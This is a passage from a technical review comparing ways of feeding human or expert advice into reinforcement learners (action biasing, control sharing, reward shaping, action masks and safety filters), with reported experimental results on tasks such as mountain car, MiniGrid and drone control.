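| 8. Potential-based shaping | Add c·[φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)] to the reward, with φ(s) = max Ĥ(s, a) | Little effect |

Action biasing and control sharing were also the only methods that earned more over the whole run than an agent that just followed the best trainer's model. Over the last 100 episodes, the two performed about equally well. The benefit was more than an early advantage, since most of the methods that had beaten SARSA(λ) after 500 episodes were still ahead of it when Knox and Stone let it learn alone for 1,000.

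The initial Q-values had a large effect. SARSA(λ) alone did best with optimistic values of 0, which is higher than any possible return in this task. Almost every method that added advice to SARSA(λ) worked better with pessimistic values of about −120, roughly the return of a fairly good policy.

Knox and Stone found the reason by tracing the values step by step. With optimistic values, trying an action lowers its estimated value. If the learning rate is 0.5, one guided step lowers the recommended action's value from 0 to −0.5, while the actions the trainer dislikes stay at 0. Following the advice therefore makes the recommended actions look worse than the others, and the learner can correct this only by trying the actions the advice steers it away from. With pessimistic values, following a good route raises the estimates along it. In a state 60 steps from the goal, for example, the estimate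 rises from −120 towards −60.

Reward shaping performed better than the overall ranking suggests. Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing were the only methods that beat SARSA(λ) in total reward with both kinds of starting value. With optimistic starting values, reward shaping was the only method that consistently ended with a better policy than SARSA(λ) alone.

The corridor shows why the potential-based method did badly. If a trainer gives 1 for right and −1 for left in every cell, φ(s), the highest approval available in a state, is 1 everywhere, so the change in φ is always zero and the learner receives no advice. Knox and Stone concluded that approval mostly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which would not have used information about states anyway. Their formula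 also lacks a discount factor and, as printed, rewards each step for the change that the previous action caused. This result is weak evidence against potential-based shaping, because a measure of progress, such as the car's mechanical energy, would be a more natural potential.

Knox and Stone noticed that methods that changed the value model at the start did poorly, while those whose influence faded did well. They had tuned the learning rate and other settings for SARSA(λ) alone and kept them for every method, so the settings may have been wrong for methods that altered the model. The effect of fading is hard to separate from the effect of the method itself, because reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing all faded, but the potential-based method and Q augmentation did not.

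### Four methods over a range of β

The 2010 results used the best weight for each method, which a practitioner would not know in advance. In 2012, Knox and Stone therefore tested the four successful methods over a range of β values on mountain car and cart pole. In cart pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. They used two trainers' models for mountain car, with at least 40 runs of 500 episodes, and one model for cart pole, with runs of 150 episodes. One of the two researchers had trained the cart pole model.

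In the TAMER experiments, a method counted as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) and the frozen TAMER agent in total reward and in end-of-run performance. Action biasing and control sharing passed on both tasks. Q augmentation passed on cart pole but did significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping beat SARSA(λ) on mountain car, but on cart pole it made no significant difference even with its best β.

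Knox and Stone compared how badly each method did with its worst β, how wide its range of useful β values was, and whether any value worked on both tasks. On all three, action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

The scale of β differs greatly between the methods. Knox and Stone put the upper end of the useful range for action biasing near 100 on mountain car and 200 on cart pole. For control sharing, which uses β, capped at 1, as a probability, the figures were 2 and 1. Good policies on mountain car have returns of about −100, so with β = 100 even a modest difference in predicted approval can outweigh everything the agent has learned. Action biasing at that setting therefore starts out much like control sharing, with the trainer's model determining nearly every action, and the model's influence becomes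 slight only after β has shrunk.

On mountain car, a raw approval bonus can be large enough that the agent gains by putting off the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, so if β is 1 and the model predicts an approval of 1.5 for well-timed pushes, each such push gives a net reward of 0.5. If β shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, this net reward stays positive for the first 21 episodes. A smaller β avoids the problem but gives the agent less guidance.

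### Testing the explanation

Knox and Stone's explanation for the ranking is that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update of the action values. In their view, reward shaping is meant to guide exploration but does so only indirectly, by changing the reward. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from experience.

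By definition, action biasing and Q augmentation use the same sum to choose an action and differ only in the update. In the experiments, Knox and Stone also reduced β over time for every method except Q augmentation, so the difference in performance between the two could come from the update, the reduction in β, or both.

Another possible explanation for action biasing's better results is that its advice lasted longer. In a table, using Q + βĤ for both action selection and updates, as Q augmentation does, has the same effect as adding βĤ to the usual starting values, Q₀. Knox and Stone make the related point that Q augmentation is equivalent to look-ahead advice. The advice is then only an initial guess, like a potential, and with a learning rate of 0.5, three updates to an action's value remove seven-eighths of that guess. Under action biasing, the same three updates leave the bonus untouched,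 and it shrinks only on schedule. This would favour action biasing when the trainer is good, as in these experiments, and count against it when the trainer is bad.

Behboudian and colleagues found evidence both for and against the rule. Their annealed action biasing learned faster than their corrected form of reward-based advice, as Knox and Stone would predict. But they also reran the original, uncorrected method, which delivers advice only through the reward, and with good advice it learned faster than SARSA on both a 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole. Changing the reward can therefore speed up learning considerably, although bad advice misled this same method.

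Behboudian and colleagues also used advice differently from TAMER. Their method biased the choice of action with a learned long-term value, whereas TAMER uses predicted approval directly. They consider their approach more general because it accounts for the later consequences of following advice. It suits an expert who rewards single steps, but if the trainer has already weighed the consequences, as Knox and Stone assume, the method would count them twice.

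### Training while the agent learns

In these experiments, the trainer finished giving feedback before the agent began to learn from the task reward. Knox and Stone also wanted to let a trainer step in at any time. A single β that fades with each episode does not work for this, because the trainer may have just corrected the agent in one part of the task and never commented on another.

Their solution keeps a record of where the trainer has been active. The program describes each state by a set of features f, each between 0 and 1, and gives every feature a trace e, also between 0 and 1. While the trainer is training, the trace of each active feature grows:

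eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 fᵢ)

At other times, all traces shrink by a constant factor. The influence of Ĥ in a given state is then

β = c × (Σ eᵢfᵢ) / (Σ fᵢ),

where c is the maximum influence. Suppose a state activates two features, at 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.9, so with c = 100, β is 90. In a part of the task where the traces have faded to 0.05, β is only 5, and the agent relies mostly on its own values. For action biasing, the program keeps separate features for each action. Control sharing hands over the whole decision, so its β can depend only on the state.

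Control sharing switches abruptly between the trainer's model and the learner's policy, so the agent may do many different things, some good and some bad, within a short time. Knox and Stone point out that this makes it harder for the trainer to give clear feedback. This problem does not arise with a finished model.

Knox and Stone tested action biasing and control sharing with training from the first episode and with training that began later, after 20 episodes on mountain car or 25 on cart pole. All the versions earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone. The version closest to SARSA(λ), control sharing with late training on cart pole, still earned almost twice as much. However, each condition had only three runs, because every run needed a new training session of about 8 to 15 minutes, and one of the researchers was the trainer. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the sample is too small to show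 statistical significance.

Training from the start gave the highest total reward. The groups were also compared over equally long periods starting when training began, to see whether the earlier, unaided learning had been useful. The agents that had first learned alone did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they received less training. So an agent need not discard what it has learned when a trainer arrives.

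### Later comparisons

The ranking comes from two small tasks with value-based learners. The form of reward shaping that ranked last was not the potential-based form recommended on theoretical grounds. It added a bonus of raw approval that faded over time, so it was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only once the bonus had vanished. Later studies have varied the tasks, the learners and the source of the advice.

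When Griffith and colleagues tested Advise, action biasing performed clearly better than control sharing, a gap that Knox and Stone had not seen. The fixed settings in the Advise tests may explain part of this gap.

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* repeated the comparison of all four methods with Q-learning on a small Pac-Man game and cart-pole. Ten volunteers each trained an agent five times, in runs that took 1 to 1.5 hours, and gave advice on about 1 per cent of the steps. On Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing generally did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation. On cart-pole, which the volunteers found harder to judge, all four methods were only slightly better than Q-learning alone. In simulations of cart-pole with advice barely better than chance, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the other two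 methods.

The same study tested an algorithm that tries all four methods and gives priority to whichever has earned the most task reward. On Pac-Man, it chose action biasing far more often than the others for most of the run and did better than any single method. People also trained better agents than a program that always recommended the action from one winning policy. The program marked every other way of winning as wrong, while people approved of several good strategies. Most studies use a simulated trainer because it costs less, and they can therefore underestimate how useful human advice is.

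Action guidance has also worked on a larger problem. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) replaced the fixed fading schedule with a choice, at the start of each episode, between the advice and the learner's own policy. They warn that a program that always picks the option with the best returns so far may keep following mediocre advice, because the learner does worse until it has had time to improve. Their simplest method tosses a coin for each episode and drops the advice permanently once its average return falls below the learner's. This is control sharing by whole episodes, with a stopping rule instead of a schedule. Versions of the approach sped up learning with good advice and avoided getting stuck with bad advice in four settings, including the video game Pong, which a neural-network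 Q-learner played from raw pixels.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) provides the most useful check of whether the results depend on the learning algorithm. Its agent defended a simulated computer network and learned with PPO, which Knox and Stone's analysis does not cover. The teacher was another PPO agent, trained for 100 episodes so that it could help early on without being hard to outperform. The researchers tested four ways of using the teacher's recommendations, each with 10 runs of 500 episodes.

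| Use of the teacher's recommendation | Effect compared with PPO alone |
|---|---|
| Bonus of 2.5 for the recommended action and 1 for another action on the same computer | No noticeable improvement |
| Mask that makes other actions impossible at first, then only less likely | High reward from the start, about 50, with a dip to about 40 as the mask faded |
| Extra training loss that pushes the policy towards the recommended action | Matched the teacher by about episode 20, against about episode 110 alone |
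| Recommendation as an extra input | No noticeable improvement |

The benefit was temporary, and by about episode 180 PPO alone had caught up with the agents that used the extra loss. Stopping the bonus suddenly at episode 40 and reducing it gradually both led to a final reward of about 60, the same as PPO alone.

Like Knox and Stone, Tholl and colleagues found that a reward bonus was weaker than direct control over actions, and that adding the advice as an input didn't help. The bonus was probably weaker partly because an agent has to try the recommended action before the bonus can teach it anything. An agent choosing at random among 50 actions takes the recommended one about once in every 50 steps, while a mask makes it take that action every time. But Tholl and colleagues report only one pair of bonus sizes, so a better-tuned bonus might have done more.

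Tholl and colleagues ranked the extra loss first, which does not fit the rule that methods do worse the more they affect the update. This loss, −log π(a | s) for the recommended action a, changes only the update. It teaches the policy to imitate the teacher in each state, whereas a reward-shaping bonus becomes part of a long-term return that the learner has to estimate. Reward shaping may therefore be weak because it acts indirectly, through the return, rather than because it changes the update.

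A plausible explanation for the dip after masking is that the agent performs well while the teacher is choosing but has learned little about choosing for itself by the time the mask begins to lift. If a mask permits only one action, that action has a probability of 1 whatever the network's scores are, so the policy learns nothing from a correctly masked policy-gradient update on that step. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a follow-up in the same field, combined masking with the extra loss so that the agent would adjust its policy to match the actions it took under the mask.

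All these experiments used bonuses for approved or recommended actions. Syed's potential-based shaping, which rewarded actual progress towards the goal, did almost as well as a mask when the facts were correct.

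## What happens when the rule is wrong or incomplete

Shaping and masking did about equally well in Syed's key-and-door task when the facts were correct. They performed differently when Syed removed facts or replaced them with false ones, keeping the task and the learner the same.

### A key, a door and three facts

The task comes from the MiniGrid collection. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, or "toggle" (open) the thing in front of it. It sees only the 7 × 7 cells ahead of it. According to Farama, which maintains MiniGrid, an agent that succeeds earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps), so one that uses a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91.

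Syed stored the expert rule as a knowledge graph, a list of facts that each link two things by a relation. Three facts are critical: the agent can pick up a key, a key opens a door, and a door blocks the way to the goal. The mask uses the graph to decide when to block "pick up" and "toggle". The potential is

Φ = 0.5 × (1 if the agent carries the key + 2 if it sees an open door + 1 if it sees the goal),

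and each term counts only if the graph contains the matching fact.

Syed first checked that the benefit came from the content of the facts. As a control, Syed shuffled the graph by randomly re-pairing the two ends of its facts, which kept the number of facts but destroyed their meaning. Shuffling lowered the area under the learning curve from 0.65 to 0.45 with shaping and from 0.69 to 0.34 with the mask, both close to the 0.39 without a graph, so extra rewards or fewer actions were not enough by themselves.

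### Missing facts and false facts

Syed then varied the number of critical facts from zero to three and kept the rest of the graph unchanged. In a second version, the remaining critical facts were false. The program made each false fact by keeping the first thing and the relation and picking a wrong second thing at random, as in "a key opens green". The table gives the area under the learning curve over fifteen runs. An agent without a graph scored 0.39.

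| Critical facts | Shaping, correct | Shaping, false | Mask, correct | Mask, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Shaping helped with just one correct fact, but the mask helped only with all three. With two, the mask did slightly worse than no rule. When the facts were false, the masked agent never solved the task, while the shaped agent learned about as well as an agent without a graph.

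That last result is weaker evidence for the safety of shaping than it looks. The potential gives credit for carrying the key only if the graph contains the true fact about keys. A false fact therefore removes that part of the bonus without rewarding useless behavior. The experiment shows that shaping loses its benefit when the facts are false, but it hardly tests a potential that encourages the wrong behavior.

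### Why a mask with less knowledge blocks the wrong actions

To see how the mask failed, Syed repeated the random-play test with worse graphs and counted how often the mask blocked a chance to pick up the key or to open the door with it.

| Critical facts | All actions blocked | Needed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3, correct | 26.2% | 0% |
| 2, correct | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| 1, correct | 17.8% | 53.3% |
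| 0 | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| 3, false | 13.4% | 81.6% |

A mask built from a worse graph blocks fewer actions overall but more of the ones the agent needs. Syed's rule permits an action everywhere if the graph has no knowledge of that kind of action, but a graph with no critical facts still contains other facts. If these name some other object that the agent can pick up, the rule treats the list of such objects as complete and blocks "pick up" in front of the key.

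The percentages fit this explanation. MiniGrid has seven actions, and 14.3 per cent is one in seven, which suggests that without critical facts the mask removes exactly one action at every step. That action is probably "pick up", while "toggle" stays available because the graph no longer contains anything about opening doors. Blocking either action makes the task impossible.

The middle rows fit too. If the program chooses the surviving facts at random, the fact about picking up keys is missing from two-thirds of the graphs with one critical fact and from one-third of those with two. Two-thirds and one-third of 81.6 are 54.4 and 27.2, close to the measured 53.3 and 28.6. The mask's gradual decline would then come from averaging runs it left solvable with runs it made impossible. Which facts are missing would matter more than how many.

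*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* supports this with masks learned from examples. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, one agent scored 45.0 with exact masks and 21.2 when learned masks replaced them. A second agent, whose mask-learner gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour, scored 48.8 with exact masks and 43.2 with learned ones. The most harmful errors concern actions that are rarely possible but essential, such as descending a staircase.

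Oswald and colleagues saw no such damage from their rule for handling objects, but their rule was correct. They require every action the rule permits to have the effect the rule predicts. Their guarantee also depends on the program correctly detecting the relevant conditions, such as whether a gripper already holds a block.

### What a mask can destroy and a potential cannot

The two methods differ formally in that a mask can make every optimal policy unavailable to the agent. This happens when every optimal policy passes through a certain state and the mask forbids all the best actions there. The best return the agent can achieve is then strictly lower than before. In the six-cell corridor, a mask that forbids stepping right in cell 3 lowers the best possible return from 0.66 to 0, however long the agent trains.

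The potential Φ(s) = −0.1 × cell number, with zero at the goal, is completely backwards. At first, it punishes the agent for every step in the right direction. By the shaping theorem, though, it raises the value of both actions in cell 3 by 0.3, so stepping right is still better. The potential misdirects the agent's early search, but the agent can still find the correct policy.

The harm a bad mask does depends on the best policy it still allows. Perkins and Barto's pendulum agent could not use the fastest manoeuvre, but it was only about 12 per cent slower. In the key-and-door task, a mask that blocks the key leaves the agent no way to succeed, because every route requires it.

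The theorem doesn't fully cover Syed's potential, which depends on what the agent sees and not on the full state of the grid. Syed measured performance by the task reward alone and found no sign that shaping had led agents to a worse final policy.

### Softening the mask

A soft mask gives the agent a chance to discover that the rule is wrong. Syed compared the soft and hard masks by measuring the share of attempts that solved the task, with ten training runs per condition.

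| Critical facts | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1, correct | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 2, correct | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 3, correct | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3, false | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The soft mask did better with incomplete facts and worse with complete ones. It barely helped when the facts were false, probably because an agent that rarely tries to pick up the key has little chance to learn why it should. In Syed's experiment, agents without a graph solved the task in 21 of 30 runs. The comparison is rough because the results come from two sets of runs, but it suggests that even the soft mask was worth using only when all three facts were present and correct.

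Syed tested only one penalty, and a smaller one might have done less harm. The mask could also handle gaps differently, by blocking an action only when the graph explicitly marks it as useless. "Pick up" would then stay available even when the fact about keys was missing. But this mask would remove fewer useless actions, and a false prohibition could still make the task impossible.

### A harmless potential can still stop a learner

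All these results are for PPO. Syed also tested a tabular Q-learner, and shaping made it much worse even though the facts were correct. Without a graph, the area under the curve was 0.26 and the solve rate was 0.37. Shaping lowered them to 0.13 and 0.03, while the mask raised them to 0.38 and 0.51.

Syed's explanation is that the shaping reward was large compared with the task reward and changed with every turn of the agent's head. PPO can smooth out these changes by averaging over batches of experience, whereas a tabular learner updates on each one directly. But reducing the potential didn't solve the problem in a separate test, where the solve rate was 0.53 without shaping and at most 0.02 with shaping at each of five scales. At the smallest scale, the area under the curve recovered to 0.32, slightly above the 0.30 without shaping, but the solve rate was zero. The learner must have earned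 some reward during training, so it seems to have found the goal at times without settling on a policy that reached it.

The starting values may be part of the problem. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive conditions under which a first success makes a learner more likely to repeat it. If the table starts at zero, the potential just before the goal must be smaller than the reward for reaching it. Syed's potential can reach 2, while the reward is at most 1. An agent that enters the goal with the key in hand and the open door in view receives at most 1 − 2 = −1 for finishing, so the successful action looks worse than the untried ones.

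Wiewiora's equivalence leads to the same conclusion. Shaping with this potential amounts to starting some of the table's entries at 2, so wandering with the key and the door in view initially has a higher estimated value than finishing. With Syed's learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.99, a step between two situations valued at 2 lowers the first value by only 0.002, so an entry needs about 700 updates to fall to half. Neither argument explains the failure at the smallest scale, where the potential never exceeds 0.4.

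Learning can stall even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. A Q-learner whose table started at 0 converged quickly, but with starting values of −1 or 1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

### Plans with mistakes in them

Unlike Syed's false facts, research on plans tests misleading potentials. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016), Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko studied an agent that collects flags in a maze and then leaves. The potential rises each time the agent completes a step of a plan. If the plan includes a flag that doesn't exist, the agent can never complete that step or any later one, so the bonuses stop. Efthymiadis and colleagues reported that flawed plans sometimes made learning slower than having no plan, and that some agents failed to find the best policy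 within a practical time limit.

They let the agent correct the plan. The program tracks how often the agent finds each flag in the plan. When the success rate for a flag drops too low, the agent searches the room where the flag should be, trying every action from every position. The program then revises the plan if necessary. Agents that could do this outperformed agents stuck with the faulty plan. The search relies on jumping back to earlier positions, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real robot.

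Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, kept the plan and changed the potential. Their plans had missing steps, unnecessary steps, steps in the wrong order and vague steps, such as "pick up a key" when only one of two keys fits. An agent with such a plan has to work out part of the task alone. If the potential grows by the same amount per step, the agent has less time to do this later in the plan, because it loses (1 − γ)Φ on every move without progress and Φ is larger at later steps. With γ = 0.99, the bonus for going from step 1 to step 2 covers these losses for 67 further moves, while the bonus for going from step 9 to step 10 covers them for only 9.

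Müller and colleagues therefore made the potential grow by a constant factor per step, which keeps the number of moves the same throughout the plan. This version learned more efficiently than ASGRL, a method designed for faulty plans. An earlier comparison had found plan-based shaping unreliable, but in their tests even the ordinary version could match ASGRL if the program met the theorem's conditions, such as a potential of zero at the end of every episode. So some of shaping's bad reputation with imperfect knowledge may come from faulty code.

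### Other grids and a hospital dataset

Syed repeated the comparison in six MiniGrid tasks, using PPO and correct facts. Two of the tasks have no keys or doors, so the facts are irrelevant to them. The table shows the area under the learning curve over ten runs.

| Task | No graph | Shaping | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Room with lava | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Key and door, small | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
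| Key and door, larger | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Key in a corridor | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Irrelevant facts made little difference. In the harder tasks, where PPO alone learned almost nothing, the mask outperformed shaping every time, so a designer who avoids masks for fear of errors gives up some performance if the facts are correct.

The last test used records of 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learner chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. Syed supplied medical facts as extra features or as shaping, but did not test a mask. The estimated value of the learned policy was 8.83 without the facts, 8.79 with them as features and 8.87 with them as shaping, each with an uncertainty of nearly 0.3, so the facts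 had no detectable effect.

Syed suggests that the medical graph was too incomplete, because two of the five concepts that the method relied on had no connections in it. That may be right, but in the grid world shaping helped even with only one of the three critical facts. A likelier reason is that shaping helps largely by steering exploration, and the medical learner could not explore because it worked from fixed records.

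### Masks that people designed

Syed deliberately damaged a correct rule. In practice, a rule is more often a reasonable guideline that is sometimes wrong. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* tested several such guidelines with PPO.

In one problem, a company must keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24 all day. It can switch off the air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each time. The agent learns only at the end of the day whether it has succeeded. The mask allows the agent to switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast for the next period exceeds a threshold. The table shows the share of 100 test days on which the agent stayed below the limit, by threshold and typical forecast error.

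| Forecast error | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

With noisy forecasts, the mask sometimes blocks a switch-off that the company needs. If the load in some period would be 1.30 and the threshold is 1.20, the mask wrongly blocks the switch-off 16 per cent of the time when the forecast error is 0.10, and 40 per cent when it is 0.40. The agent still did far better with this mask than without one. An agent that acts at random uses up its three switch-offs within about six of the day's 96 periods, so without a mask it almost never experiences a successful day. The mask's errors also varied from day to day, whereas Syed's mask blocked the same essential action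 every time.

The strictest threshold worked best here, but it was still below the limit. A threshold of 1.40 would forbid switching off in periods with a forecast of 1.30, and those periods are among the ones that break the limit. The percentages come from one trained agent per setting, so small differences between cells mean little.

In the second problem, a sensible guideline makes things worse. An agent orders stock for a warehouse, paying for each item it stores and each sale it misses. The guideline, called the base-stock rule, is to order enough to bring stored and incoming items up to a fixed total. One mask limited the agent to orders within ten items of the recommended amount, and the other to orders of at least that amount.

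The base-stock rule approaches the optimal policy as missed sales become more expensive. When a missed sale cost four times as much as storing an item and delivery times varied, the two masks reduced the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. When a missed sale cost the same as storing an item, they raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79.

The second mask had a small flaw that proved expensive. With equal costs, the fixed level was 18 items, and the agent could order only in multiples of ten. If it had 17 items in stock or on the way, one short of that level, the mask forced it to order ten more, twice the average demand per period.

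## What happens when the environment changes or the rule is removed

Syed made a rule go wrong by altering its facts while the task stayed the same. A rule can also go wrong because the task changes. Critics often say that expert rules generalise poorly. According to *Reward-Zero* (2026), for example, shaping is hard to transfer between domains because it is sensitive to the design of the potential. This criticism combines three claims that need different evidence: that the rule no longer fits the new environment, that the trained policy fails there or fails without the rule, and that people have to redo the design work.

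### A rule that meets a wall

Suppose an agent stands on the bottom row of a grid, and the goal is one cell up and one cell to the right. Under the rule "move towards the goal", the agent goes up if the goal is higher and the way is clear, and otherwise goes right. On an open grid, it arrives in two steps. Now add a wall to the agent's right and a ceiling over its cell and the three cells to its left. The agent has to walk four cells left, away from the goal, then one up and five right.

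An untrained learner that picks among four actions at random makes the four leftward moves in a row with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. Under control sharing with β = 0.5, the agent steps left only if the learner gets to choose and then picks left. That happens on one step in eight, so the probability falls to (1/8)⁴ = 1/4096. With β = 1, the rule chooses every action, so the agent never gets out.

An agent can also get out by wandering back and forth. This takes the random learner 40 steps on average without the rule, but 1,552 with β = 0.5, because the rule keeps pushing the agent back towards the corner. Annealing β reduces the delay. On Knox and Stone's schedule, β falls to 0.1 after 114 episodes, and the average is then 69 steps. Past the end of the wall, the rule is right again and helps the agent reach the goal. A hard mask that forbids moves away from the goal would trap the agent permanently.

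Distance-based shaping misleads the agent in the same place. Let Φ(s) be minus the number of steps to the goal on an open grid, with γ = 0.99. The potential is −2 at the start, so the four moves to the left earn extra rewards of −0.97, −0.96, −0.95 and −0.94, while bumping into the wall earns 0.02. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero soon prefers bumping. If it acts at random on one step in ten, its probability of making the four moves in a row is then (1/40)⁴, or about 1 in 2.6 million. At this stage, shaping hinders the agent more than control sharing with β = 0.5 does.

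But the preference fades. The value of bumping approaches 0.02 + 0.99 × 2 = 2, and the value of the first step left approaches −0.97 + 0.99 × 3 = 2, so the learner eventually has no reason to prefer either. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of bumping gets halfway to 2 after about 138 updates. The detour is still the best policy because, by the shaping theorem, every path from the start collects a total bonus of 2, and reaching the goal in ten steps adds 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, from a task reward of 1. A constant β would keep pushing the agent towards the corner even after it had learned the way round.

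The designer could repair the potential by measuring distance along the free path, which is 10 steps long from the start. Every step of the detour would then earn a bonus of about 1. This requires a map of the new layout.

### Rewards that fit only some layouts

Ordinary rewards can also stop working well when the layout changes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found this in a study of 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. In the study's task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only if it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Success is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each participant had to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were.

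When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the final rewards led an optimal agent to do the task properly, compared with 47 per cent when the two were as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward gave the agent 1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it had only one of the two needs and −0.05 when it had both. An agent that stays at the water therefore gets about 0.5 per step without ever eating. Compared with staying there, each step spent fed and not thirsty gains 0.5, and each step spent hungry and thirsty on the way back to the water loses 0.55. If the food is three steps away, a trip gives the agent about seven fed, not-thirsty steps and three hungry, thirsty ones, for a net gain of roughly 2. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets about four fed, not-thirsty steps and six hungry, thirsty ones, for a net loss of roughly 1.4. At that distance,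 the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and go hungry.

Some rules are less tied to a layout. If the lava moves in one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, the shield's list of permitted actions is out of date, but the safety condition still applies, and their toolkit can recompute the list from a new model. A learned Lyapunov function is harder to update this way because the evidence for it comes from the states the old policy visited.

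### Taking the mask away

Shaping and annealed control sharing both produce a policy that can act without the rule, but an agent trained with a mask may never have had to choose actions without the mask.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, published in March 2026, tested how agents trained only with correct masks perform without them. On Corridor-5, a MiniHack task in which the agent has to open doors, scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. In Craftax, all three network designs ended at −0.9, including the best, which had scored 45.6 with masks.

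The network never learned to avoid the actions that the mask blocked. Opening a door is valuable next to a closed door, so training raises the logit for that action there. Elsewhere the action is masked and its logit gets no gradient, so training doesn't lower it. The network's internal features were also similar in both kinds of place, with a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training. A high logit learned at the door can therefore carry over to an empty corridor. If the logit there is 3 and the ten other actions have logits of 0, an agent without the mask would try to open a non-existent door on 67 per cent of its steps.

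The paper's text describes the masks as removed, but its results table lists the collapsed agents' scores under predicted masks, and those agents had never trained a predictor. If an untrained predictor determined which actions the agents could take, it may have caused part of the collapse.

The proposed remedy, feasibility classification, gives the network a second task during training. For every action, a small classifier reads the network's internal features and predicts whether the action is possible in the current state. The total training loss is

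L = L_PPO + λ·L_classification,

with λ = 10 in the experiments. The correct mask still governs which actions the agent takes, but the classification errors now teach the network to tell a staircase or a door from an empty corridor. The best version, which gives more weight to errors that affect behaviour, reduced the correlation between features to about 0.4. After training, the predictions replace the mask, permitting any action with a predicted probability above 0.5.

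With predicted masks, this version scored 43.2 on Craftax, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The remedy therefore prevents the collapse but doesn't produce a better agent than unmasked training. Its advantage is earlier learning. With masks and classification, the same network design reached a return of 1.0 on Corridor-5 after 65 per cent of training, compared with 84 per cent without masks.

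Feasibility classification also needs a correct mask throughout training to supply the labels. This suits a robot that trains in a simulator, where the program knows which actions are possible, and then works where that information is unavailable. The experiments covered only discrete actions and symbolic observations, and the agents stayed in the games they had trained on. The results show what can happen when an agent loses its rule, but give little evidence of what would happen in an unfamiliar game.

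### Keeping the rule in place

A designer can avoid the problem by leaving the rule switched on. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied a filter for a small drone. The filter works like a post-shield. It simulates each proposed action with a model of the drone and replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it can certify as safe.

They warn that an agent trained with such a filter may come to depend on it, as it can on a mask. Adding the filter only after training can also cause problems. A controller trained without the filter and then flown with it followed its path poorly because it kept attempting moves that the filter blocked. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate.

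To reduce the dependence, they subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action:

penalty = α × (size of the correction)².

When α is 1, if the agent proposes 0.8 and the filter changes it to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09. This combines the two families of methods. The filter controls the action, and the shaping penalty teaches the agent to need the filter less. The penalty does not guarantee that the agent will be safe without the filter, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter stays on after training.

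*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports keeping the safety filter on after training. It proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can, in the limit, perform as well as one trained under explicit safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots in a competitive touchdown game, where each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. But the filter must also remain valid. If a drone starts carrying a heavy load, for example, the filter may certify actions as safe using a model that no longer describes the drone.

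### A trained policy in an unfamiliar environment

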